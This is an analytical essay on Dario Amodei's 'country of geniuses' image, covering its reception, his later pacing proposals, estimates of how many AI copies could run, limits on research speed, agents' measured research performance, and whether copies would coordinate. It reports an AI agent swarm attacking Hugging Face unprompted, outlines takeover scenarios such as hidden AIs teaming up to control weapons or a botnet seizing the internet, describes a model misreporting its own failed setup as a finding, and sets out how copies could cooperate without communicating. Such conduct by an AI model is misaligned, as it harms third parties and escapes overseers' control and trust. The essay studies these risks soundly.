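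Readers continued the argument in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *On The Adolescence of Technology*. One said the pessimists had argued carefully for single-minded AI as a conclusion, rather than making it a "hidden assumption". On this view, an AI could pursue very complicated values as ruthlessly as if it had only one. Another commenter, having just read *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, had little sympathy with Yudkowsky's complaints about caricature. Much of this dispute is about whether the humanlike mixture of motives that Anthropic finds in present models would survive in far more capable ones, and experiments on present models cannot settle that.

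### Mercenaries, subjects and neighbours

If the country does as it is told, Amodei calls it a country of mercenaries, because people all over the world could rent its geniuses.

The size of the AI population hardly matters for terrorism, since one patient expert is enough to help one murderer. Amodei argues that the ability to kill on a huge scale and the wish to do it rarely occur in the same person. Someone who can make a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill thousands doesn't know how. A rented AI genius would supply the missing skill. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas.

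Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that most violent people may lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with expert help, and that a disease might infect the attacker too. He grants this but calls it flimsy protection when one successful attack could kill millions.

A human mercenary can refuse a job or go to the police. Anthropic tries to give Claude some of that discretion by training it to refuse help with biological weapons, and runs separate filters to catch what the training misses. For some models, the filters account for close to 5 per cent of the total running cost. A competitor could save that money by leaving them out, so Amodei expects that governments will eventually have to require such protections.

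A seizure of power, by contrast, requires one owner to command all the copies. Obedient copies would never refuse a dictator's order. Amodei imagines swarms of armed drones, a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, propaganda fitted to each citizen, and a "virtual Bismarck" to plan strategy. Other countries would be like mice at war with humans. He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would deter the owner, because the geniuses might learn to find submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches.

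Amodei answers that only a comparable country of geniuses could match the first one's drones and hackers. The image of a possible enemy thus becomes an argument for building such a country oneself. The possible culprit that worries him most is the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that lead in AI, undemocratic states with large datacentres, and AI companies.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article shared on the EA Forum, disputes the top of that list. It argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others, and it notes that Amodei himself concedes the Chinese people are the most likely victims. Amodei could answer that any government with a self-reinforcing lead could dominate the rest, and that he would rather the leader were answerable to voters. But he would then be conceding part of the criticism,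 because an unmatched American lead would also be dangerous to a small country, to which American voters would not be answerable.

Amodei's economic worry depends on the range of work the copies can do, and it applies even if they aren't malicious and no tyrant controls them. If a machine could do only legal work, young lawyers could move into finance or consulting. If the copies are good at all three, and at most of the new jobs that growth creates, people have fewer jobs to move into. Amodei repeated his 2025 forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

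He also estimated what the owner might earn, valuing the world's labour at $60 trillion a year. A company that did a quarter of that work at a fifth of the human price would take in a twentieth of the total, or $3 trillion a year. The comparison with a country doesn't hold here. A country of 50 million hard-working people would spend its earnings on foreign cars, films and holidays. Copies of an AI buy nothing for themselves, so the company keeps whatever is left after paying for chips and electricity.

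Even if the copies were loyal, their owners decent and the wealth widely shared, such rapid change would still have indirect effects. Amodei's examples include much longer lives, changes that make people smarter but less stable, religions invented by AI, and people who let a machine tell them what to say at every moment. The country here resembles the one in his 2024 essay, and the danger comes from how well it does its work.

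### What a country has and a product lacks

Amodei admits that his analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could be anything from completely obedient to alien. The word "country" is also misleading in ways he doesn't discuss.

Foreign officials have no right to enter a sovereign country, inspect or retrain its people, or turn off their electricity, but a datacentre is under some government's jurisdiction and has an owner, a power supplier and a local police force. If the 50 million geniuses were in Texas, a sensible first step for Amodei's adviser would be to telephone the company that runs them. The word "country" makes readers think of armies, alliances and deterrence, and forget the ordinary methods that governments use on products, such as inspection, liability and recall. Amodei recommended methods of that kind in June 2026, when he compared AI models to aeroplanes that an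 authority can ground.

The word "country" also suggests that the geniuses act as one. Real countries make decisions through parliaments, ministries or dictators, but Amodei describes no such institution among the geniuses. He treats them as one agent when he asks whether the country is hostile, but as millions of separate agents when he considers terrorists hiring a few of them. He also compares a misaligned AI to a person who does severe harm despite having been taught not to, perhaps because of an abnormal brain, mistreatment or bad surroundings. In a human country such people are a minority, and the others restrain them. Copies of one model have all had the same training, so the comparison gives little idea of how many would go wrong together.

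Above all, the word "country" obscures the fact that the AI would have an owner. At the start of the thought experiment the country materialises. In reality a company would design it, pay for it and decide to switch it on, and the company or a government could stop the project at many points. Amodei runs one of the companies most likely to do this. He does discuss the owners when he turns to the seizure of power, and he writes that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to name such companies as a danger. In June he compared AI companies with the East India Company, a business that took on some of the characteristics of a state, and wrote that neither companies nor governments could safely be given full control of AI.

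The word "country" fits the copies better as their owner loses control of them. As long as a company can retrain the copies and cut off their power, they are its workforce. If they escaped to servers that nobody could find or shut down, they would have something like territory and independence, and a government would be right to treat them as a foreign power. "Country" therefore suits the worry about autonomy better than the other four worries, which could all arise while the owner was still in control.

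### How readers took it

Press reports made the thought experiment sound more certain than it was. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, whose writers saw the essay before publication, quoted it under the label "AI with nation-state power". It replaced the adviser, all five questions and the admission that the analogy was imperfect with an ellipsis, so the quotation went straight from the description of the 50 million people to the conclusion that the country was dangerous.

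The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's report turned the supposition into a prediction that every AI cluster would have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. In discussing cluster size, Amodei had written only of "millions" of copies. Quartz counted the phrase 12 times in the new essay, three times as many as in the 2024 essay. It also described the systems as "coordinating flawlessly", though Amodei had written only that they could collaborate as humans do.

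Quartz also read the essay as a positioning statement by the head of a leading laboratory. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, expected this suspicion and rejected it. She saw Amodei as someone unusually close to the technology who felt obliged to describe what he thought was coming, and who took opposing arguments seriously.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its proposed remedies than for its warnings. Amodei supported laws in California and New York that require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, and he noted that the laws exempt firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted to burden small competitors. A response in Lawfare objected that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost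 of compliance, and argued for judging the laws by companies' actual experience.

There is a larger mismatch between Amodei's warning and his remedies. An adviser who had just reported the worst threat in a century would probably recommend more than disclosure rules and a ban on selling chips to the enemy. Amodei argued that the evidence did not yet justify harsher rules, and that clumsy ones would provoke a backlash. He also thought that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian states would keep developing it. Mowshowitz accepted that AI might advance more slowly than Amodei expected, but not that the dangers might never materialise if it kept advancing. He said the realistic hope was that people would find ways to deal with them.

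### From a country to a swarm

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June, Amodei used the phrase again but doubled the virtual country's population to 100 million geniuses. He imagined 10 million assigned to each of several tasks, including military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. A nation with this workforce facing one three years behind, he suggested, might be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. In January, the adviser had to ask whether the country was loyal. In this passage, the country is already under someone's direction and is again a national asset, as it had been in most of Anthropic's statements to the government.

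By September he had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI was now helping to build its successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. His second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to.

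He set out these reasons, and the plan that followed from them, without using the phrase "country of geniuses". He wrote of a "swarm" that had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was still describing many AIs acting as a hostile power, but "swarm" implies closer coordination than "country", because a country's citizens can disagree with one another. Because he could cite an actual incident, with a date and a victim, Amodei also no longer needed to ask officials to imagine one.

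His plan treated AI as a product of companies. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. With their governments' help, companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately.

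In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The objection is strongest against the voluntary part of the plan, since Amodei also asked governments to require evaluators at other companies and said some coordination would need government support.

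Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported the proposal. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance of advanced technology. Trump's answer treats powerful AI as the prize in a race, as Clark had done before Congress a year earlier, and leaves out the possibility that the AI might have its own aims.

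In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. He introduced them using the plain term "powerful AI". He stressed that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. The country's builders were now central to his argument, whereas in January only one of the adviser's five worries had concerned them.

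In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that Amodei had asserted, but not argued, that the right choices could make the risks very small. He agreed that careless developers could make matters much worse and that safeguards solved most of the problems with existing systems. But he considered even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence, so he saw little benefit in a company racing towards it while encouraging others to copy its safety practices.

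In December the debate turned to whether people should deliberately hand power to AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quoted an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some of its decision-making to superintelligent AI. He suspected that the executives criticising this view were mostly repeating OpenAI's line, and he counted Amodei among the opponents of a handover. He also thought that no AI company had a better plan, short of not building such systems. A handover would give the copies some of the sovereignty that a company's product lacks without a fight, so a national security adviser watching for a hostile country might not see a threat.

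## How much work would a million copies do?

Amodei's 50 million geniuses, Karnofsky's 300 million copy-years and Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4 count different things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's progress and computing use, has made two estimates. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, calculated that OpenAI had enough chips to run the equivalent of about 7 million workers. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, took Amodei's phrase literally and asked whether the world's chip makers could supply a country's worth of labour. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the answer at 33 to 171 million agents running at once, based on memory shipped through 2027. The *Compute Forecast* published with the *AI 2027* scenario gives the arithmetic behind it.

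| Author | Year | Number | Speed of each | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for 2036 | 2022 | about 300 million | human | copy-years from one training run's compute |
| Cotra | 2022 | hundreds of thousands or millions | perhaps 100 times human | copies that one company deploys |
| Davidson, for GPT-4 | 2023 | 300,000 | 10 words a second | simultaneous copies on the training chips |
| Steinhardt, for 2030 | 2023 | 1.8 million | 5 times human (already included) | years of human work from one training run's compute |
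| Aschenbrenner, for about 2027 | 2024 | about 100 million | human at first | human equivalents on half of a large fleet of chips |
| Amodei | 2024 | millions | 10 to 100 times human | simultaneous copies on the training chips |
| AI 2027, for the end of 2027 | 2025 | about 1 million | 50 times human | simultaneous copies on 6 per cent of one company's computing |
| Denain and colleagues | 2025 | about 7 million | left out | human workdays, on tasks that AI can already do |
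| Amodei | 2026 | 50 million | perhaps 10 times human | people in a thought experiment |
| Li and Bye, for chips shipped by 2027 | 2026 | 33 to 171 million | that of today's best models | agents running at once, across the whole industry |

### One set of chips, three workforces

Some of these figures are copy-years, which measure an amount of work, and others are simultaneous copies, which measure a rate of work.

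Speed adds more ambiguity because the authors disagree about how fast people think. The *Compute Forecast* treats 500 words a second as 50 times human speed, which implies that a person thinks at 600 words a minute. Steinhardt used 380, and Aschenbrenner used about 75. A copy that produces 600 words a minute counts as one person in the *Compute Forecast*, about one and a half people by Steinhardt's figure, and about eight by Aschenbrenner's.

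The estimates also differ in which chips they count. Several assume that a company trains a model and then uses the whole training cluster to run it. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls this assumption irregular, and it is odd if the copies are expected to improve AI, since the company will want those chips to train the next model. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post from 2024, defends counting one training run's worth of computing because rivalry between firms, or national security rules, would stop a company from getting much more. But a company whose copies earn money has good reason to keep buying chips. Using chips for training reduces the number of copies a company can run, while buying more increases it. In *AI 2027*, a company gives its research copies 6 per cent of its chips, so it runs about a seventeenth as many as it would if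 it gave them all.

The largest disagreement is over what should count as one worker. Denain and colleagues estimated in two ways how many tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day. The first estimate was based on OpenAI's chips for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, which could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second was based on the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT was sending a day, which suggested about 20 trillion tokens with some allowance for business customers. Combining the two gave a middle estimate of about 19 trillion.

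They then converted tokens into workers. Someone who thinks 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens correspond to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to reach the same result. METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, had timed human programmers on a set of software tasks, and GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for each hour of human work. At that rate, the same chips provide between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining both methods gives a middle estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

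A third method divides the chips' computing power by that of a human brain, usually estimated at 10^15 FLOP/s, and gives only about 100,000 workers. That is about 70 times fewer than 7 million, though Denain and colleagues put the gap at 500 times, which doesn't fit their own figures. The same chips therefore provide 100,000, 7 million or 80 million workers, depending on the definition.

Tokens are an imperfect measure of work. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85 per cent of the tokens that agents used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, came from rereading stored prompts. Denain and colleagues compared their figure of 19 trillion tokens with the 35 trillion a day that Google's models reportedly processed. If much of Google's total was rereading, the two figures agree less well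 than they seem to.

Li and Bye avoided some of these problems by starting from hardware. The scarcest part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, so they used projected shipments of that memory from 2025 to 2027 to work out how many chips manufacturers could build and how many agents those chips could run. The answer depends heavily on the model, and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that the upper bound with cheap models is nearly 2 billion agents. Slow datacentre construction could delay this, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in chips' capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

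The number of copies therefore no longer looks like the least plausible part of the image. By the end of 2027 the industry could probably run a country's worth of agents, and a single company might come close. But these estimates leave out ability. Denain and colleagues count workers only on the tasks that AI can do, so their totals don't cover the rest of the work. Nobody knows how many ordinary workers it would take to match a genius, and for some problems no number would be enough. For example, ten thousand competent physicists might never have produced general relativity.

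### Ten days and eight seconds

Suppose a research project takes one person 100 days. Ten of those days go to steps that must be done in order, because each depends on the result of the last. Any number of workers can share the other 90 days of work. Ten copies would finish the project in 19 days, a hundred in just under 11 days, and a million in ten days and about eight seconds.

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. It has the same form as the earlier formula for projects that spend part of their time waiting, but uses the number of copies instead of their speed.

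The project goes 5.3 times as fast with ten copies and 9.2 times as fast with a hundred, but no number of copies can make it more than ten times as fast. Faster copies can help where more copies can't, because a copy that thinks ten times as fast could do ten days of reasoning in one. Neither faster copies nor more of them would shorten the wait for cells to grow, which is one of the limits Amodei's 2024 essay relied on.

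A sensible company would split a million copies across many projects rather than put them all on one. It could put a hundred on each of 10,000 projects and finish every one about nine times as fast as a single researcher would. The copies would then be worth having if the company could find 10,000 worthwhile projects that don't overlap. Amodei argued that biology has many such projects.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why extra workers are harder to use in research than elsewhere. A car maker that doubles its workers, machines and land can at worst build a second identical factory and make twice as many cars. A laboratory that doubles its staff and has both halves do the same work gets a second copy of the same paper, which adds nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if somebody can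 divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results.

Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". It includes simulators that let engineers test many changes at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, he argues, the available tools limit how many researchers can work usefully together, and adding researchers can't raise that limit right away. The economic models that forecasters use have no such limit. They allow for diminishing returns but still imply that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed.

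Copies have some advantages as colleagues. They start with the same knowledge and can share code and records of experiments without years of training, and Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-off improvement in coordination. AI researchers also won't leave to found a rival company. But copies of one model have similar biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make their copies more varied than any human team, but copies currently vary much less.

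Eth and Davidson's ratio r compares how fast software improves with how fast research effort has to grow. Under Trammell's argument, a value below 1 still means that progress won't explode on a fixed stock of chips, but if r is above 1, the outcome also depends on how fast the tools for sharing work improve. If they improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, progress explodes as Eth and Davidson calculated. If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough for steady growth, automation raises the growth rate once but doesn't make it keep rising. Nobody has measured which of these cases is true.

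### When the chips run short

Even perfectly coordinated researchers need equipment for their experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which uses the same chips that run the copies.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the problem with a formula that economists use for inputs that work together. Giving chips and researchers equal weight, and setting today's amount of each at 1, the pace of progress is

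(½ × chips^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If ρ is zero or higher, adding researchers can speed up progress without limit, but if it is below zero, a fixed stock of chips limits the speed. With ρ at −0.2 and no new chips, having a thousand times as many researchers makes progress about 10 times as fast, and having a million times as many makes it about 24 times as fast. However many researchers are added, progress can't be more than 32 times as fast, which matches the ceiling of about 30 that Forethought reports.

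Such a ceiling exists whenever ρ is below zero, so skeptics of an intelligence explosion can argue, as Epoch AI has, that the process has to end once chips run short. But a ceiling of 30 would still allow ten years of progress in four months. Aschenbrenner expected a workforce more than 100,000 times as large to speed up progress only tenfold. The formula gives about twentyfold for that number, so his estimate was more cautious than the ceiling requires.

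The result is also very sensitive to ρ. At −0.1 the ceiling is about 1,000 times the present pace, too high to be a practical limit, and at −0.5 it is only 4 times. Estimates of ρ from factories, where workers and machines have combined in familiar ways for decades, may not apply well to AI research.

Those who expect an explosion also reply that better software partly relieves the shortage of chips, because halving the computing needed to train a given model lets researchers run twice as many experiments on models of that size. The copies might also choose their experiments better and stop the failing ones earlier. Doubters can answer that small experiments don't always predict what happens in large models, and that the large ones keep growing. I tentatively read the formula as suggesting that scarce chips are a better argument against a millionfold acceleration than against a tenfold one.

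### Research, or everything else?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett question whether the copies would have their effect mainly through research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they cite *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of the view they oppose, because Amodei discusses biology, neuroscience and economics at length but never clearly argues that AI will bring fast growth by doing ordinary jobs.

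Part of their case is that research and development has historically contributed only about 20 per cent of the growth in labour productivity, according to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a summary and critique on the EA Forum. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, research supplies 0.4 points of that. If copies made research ten times as productive and changed nothing else, growth would rise to 5.6 per cent, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but far from explosive.

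Erdil and Barnett also argue that a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks, because most of its tasks aren't pure reasoning. A researcher has to act independently, work with images and equipment, and keep track of a project for months. An AI that could do all this could do most other jobs too, and those jobs are worth much more in total than research.

Trammell's comparison with the car factory strengthens their case. A million copies preparing tax returns do a million times as much useful work as one, since each return has a different customer, but a million copies doing research may hinder one another. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a LessWrong post about Trammell's paper, therefore applies his criticism only to technological progress and not to growth from robots replacing people at physical work.

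Still, the most valuable use of the copies may not come first. An AI company can use them on its own code within days, while hospitals and tax offices may take years to adopt them. If that early work makes the next model much better, research will have influenced all the later uses, even though it accounts for a small share of the eventual income. Income is also a poor measure of the benefits Amodei promised. A cheap cure for malaria would be worth far more to the people cured than it would add to the world's output.

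### Are the geniuses yes-men?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a more basic objection in a March 2025 essay. He thought current methods would produce a country of "yes-men on servers", because models learn to answer questions whose answers people already know. He argued that great scientists ask questions nobody has thought of, or doubt something everybody believes. He had been an excellent student himself and found that this didn't make him an exceptional researcher. Like Amodei, he used CRISPR as an example, but he took the 25-year delay as evidence that the discovery required an unusual question, where Amodei had seen evidence of how much a well-read mind could find.

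AI results in mathematics have since been a hard test of his objection. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check, though it cautioned that the others could contain errors. Anthropic claims that its Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in physics, in an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Models that do this are not just repeating what they have read. But an open problem is a question somebody has already asked, so these results refute only the part of Wolf's objection that concerns new answers.

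Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended AI research in July 2026, and described the experiment in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results and rejected both.

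Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. The failure is still informative because it came after the coding and the experiments had succeeded. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) shows how this can happen, with an example from Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A careful graduate student would have suspected the setup. If a million copies all share that weakness, having them check one another's work won't fix it.

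OpenAI's researchers give a similar account. In a survey, they said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people, although one specialist in the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention but was not at all confident that this would last. Wolf's objection therefore looks right about late 2026, with some exceptions. But he tied it to current methods, and his examples of genius are rare even among people.

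### What the fleets do now

AI companies already use large numbers of agents in their own research. Nearly all the figures on this use come from the companies, which sell the agents.

Anthropic has reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once. In September 2026 it said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much Claude had led. The company found no sustained doubling of its research speed. Also in September, Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Both statements can be true if the gain was less than twofold or too recent to count as sustained.

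OpenAI released more detailed figures in November, which the Russian technology site iXBT summarised in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing the software that serves models to users (25 per cent). OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, which could also have affected the rates.

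The amount of agent labour has grown faster than its quality. Each researcher used 5.7 agent workdays a day, up from 0.5, counting eight hours of continuous running as one workday. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's members, or 30 per cent of its computing power. The first figure suggests that six people with agents are worth roughly ten without them. If so, the agents add two thirds of a person to each researcher. Spread over 5.7 agent workdays, that makes each agent workday worth about an eighth of a human one.

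This estimate is crude because it relies on opinions and because a team's output isn't proportional to its size. But it suggests how misleading a count of copies can be. At this ratio, 30,000 agents running eight hours a day would do the work of fewer than 4,000 people.

If AI agents speed up AI research, models should eventually improve faster. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate for the industry since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The difference is small compared with an elevenfold rise in agent labour. However, new models take months to train, so the effect of this autumn's agents may not be visible yet.

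### Late 2026 against the six properties

Anthropic told the White House and Congress in 2025 that powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. By early December 2026, some of Amodei's six properties described real systems fairly well, but the most demanding did not.

The number of copies is the easiest part of the picture to accept, given Epoch AI's estimates. Models also read and write far faster than people, and customers can already buy more speed, since Fable 5.2 has a mode that runs 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. Models are slower at operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. The model can use a remote worker's tools, but not yet with more skill than the most capable humans, which is what Amodei specified.

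AI control of physical equipment has come further than many people expected. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 used robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, and that it beat most systems built specially for robots on a simulated test. Groups of agents can also work together, as the attack on Hugging Face in July showed.

The models fall short on ability and on long tasks, the two properties that make the word "genius" appropriate. An agent that fails at about two thirds of tasks lasting four to eight hours can't be relied on for weeks. Amodei also asked for more than a Nobel laureate's intelligence in most relevant fields, and although the models now prove theorems that would make a mathematician's name, they don't reach an ordinary professional standard in much other work:

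- In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. None met the standard for an employee. The month before, the best models had satisfied 65 per cent of the criteria, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.
- The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports results from July on 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The best model, Fable 5, matched a paid professional on 16.1 per cent.
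- Researchers at Berkeley built a test specifically to check the prediction that AI would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. Agents completed about one task in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

The country of geniuses had not arrived by late 2026, but early 2027 is still ahead, and the trend is some reason not to dismiss the forecast. The best score on the freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in eight months, doubling about every three months. At that rate, two more doublings would bring it to 64 per cent by January 2027. But scores rarely keep doubling as they approach 100, because the hardest projects come last, and a competent freelancer is a long way below a Nobel laureate. The forecast will probably prove too early, though perhaps by less than its critics thought in 2025. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI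 at work, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", which fits a model that is superb at some things and unreliable at others that look easier.

### An experiment on numbers

Trammell proposes a direct test of how much additional copies contribute. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. They would fix the time because progress on a long project also slows as the easy ideas run out. If doubling a group of 10,000 agents helps as much as doubling a group of ten, the standard models are safe to use over that range. If the gains stop at a hundred agents, running millions would add little until the tools for sharing work improve.

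The test would be more useful if researchers ran it twice, once with extra chips for every extra agent and once with a fixed stock. Comparing the results would show how much of any slowdown comes from a shortage of chips for experiments and how much from duplicated work. Small language models are also a favourable case for the copies, since experiments on them take little compute and a computer can score the answer. For the harder case, researchers could use Kirgis and colleagues' method. They could give an unpublished research question to groups of one, 100 and 10,000 agents, and have the original authors grade the results without knowing the size of the group.

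Measuring research at the companies themselves is harder. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5, but the ratings are judgements by Epoch's staff. A company could take measurements instead by randomly assigning teams more or fewer agents for three months, keeping their chips the same, and asking outsiders to judge the output. OpenAI has called on laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would be well placed to check those figures, including how many agents were running and how much of their work people used.

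## Would the copies act as one agent or as many?

Trammell's test would measure how much more 10,000 agents accomplish than ten on a problem that people have set. Fears of a takeover depend on whether copies would also work together on something nobody had asked for, and the main texts mostly assume an answer to that question.

Karnofsky assumed in Cold Takes that the copies would coordinate, Cotra implied it by giving every copy the same name, and Amodei left the question open. Karnofsky's argument relies on the assumption at several points. For example, when he explains how a hidden population of AIs might get control of weapons, he supposes they could team up with the AIs that people are using for cybersecurity.

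### Similar behaviour, shared goals and coordination

Copies behave similarly if they would do the same thing in the same situation. They share a goal if they are trying to bring about the same state of the world. They coordinate if each adjusts its actions to what the others are doing or what it expects them to do.

Similar behavior, similar goals and coordination can each occur without the others. A million thermostats of the same make will turn on the heating on the same cold evening without a common plan. Two chess players both want to win, which makes them opponents. A buyer and a seller coordinate on a price and a delivery date although their interests conflict.

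Cotra's copies could easily turn out like the chess players. If training leaves each copy of Alex caring about its own session's score, a million copies have a million separate goals, and one copy might gain by exposing another. If each copy instead cares about every copy's score, or about some outcome in the world, they share a single goal. Copies with identical parameters could be in either situation, so even perfect copies may need a reason to help one another. Cotra's story works only if the copies share a goal or have a plan from which every copy would gain.

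### Why copies might act as one

The argument that the copies would act as one agent starts from their shared parameters and training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (21 January 2026), which describes the values and character the company wants its model to have, lists correlation among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. Because all copies of a model have the same parameters, their choices are highly correlated, and consistent mistakes add up.

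A shared flaw can make the whole workforce fail at once, even if the average number of mistakes is no higher than it would be with independent errors. Suppose that 1,000 copies each make a certain mistake 1 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, about ten copies err on a typical occasion, and the chance that 30 or more err together is less than one in a million. Now suppose that all the copies have the same flaw, which one situation in a hundred triggers, and that they all face the same situations. All 1,000 then err on one occasion in a hundred, and none err on the others. The average is still ten mistakes per occasion.

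Real copies fall between these extremes, because chance enters into each reply and the copies see different things. Write ρ for the correlation between two copies' errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Averaging the answers of n copies is then only as reliable as averaging those of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent reviewers. A million copies are also worth about ten, because the formula can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

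Copies can also predict one another easily, since each can do so by working out what it would do in the other's place. This might let them cooperate without communicating. For example, two copies might each have to decide separately whether to help the other. If both help, each gets 3 points, and if both refuse, each gets 1. If only one helps, the helper gets nothing and the other gets 5. Someone dealing with a stranger does better by refusing, whatever the stranger does. But if a copy estimates a probability q that the other will make the same choice, its expected score is 3q for helping and 5 − 4q for refusing. Helping then looks better when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

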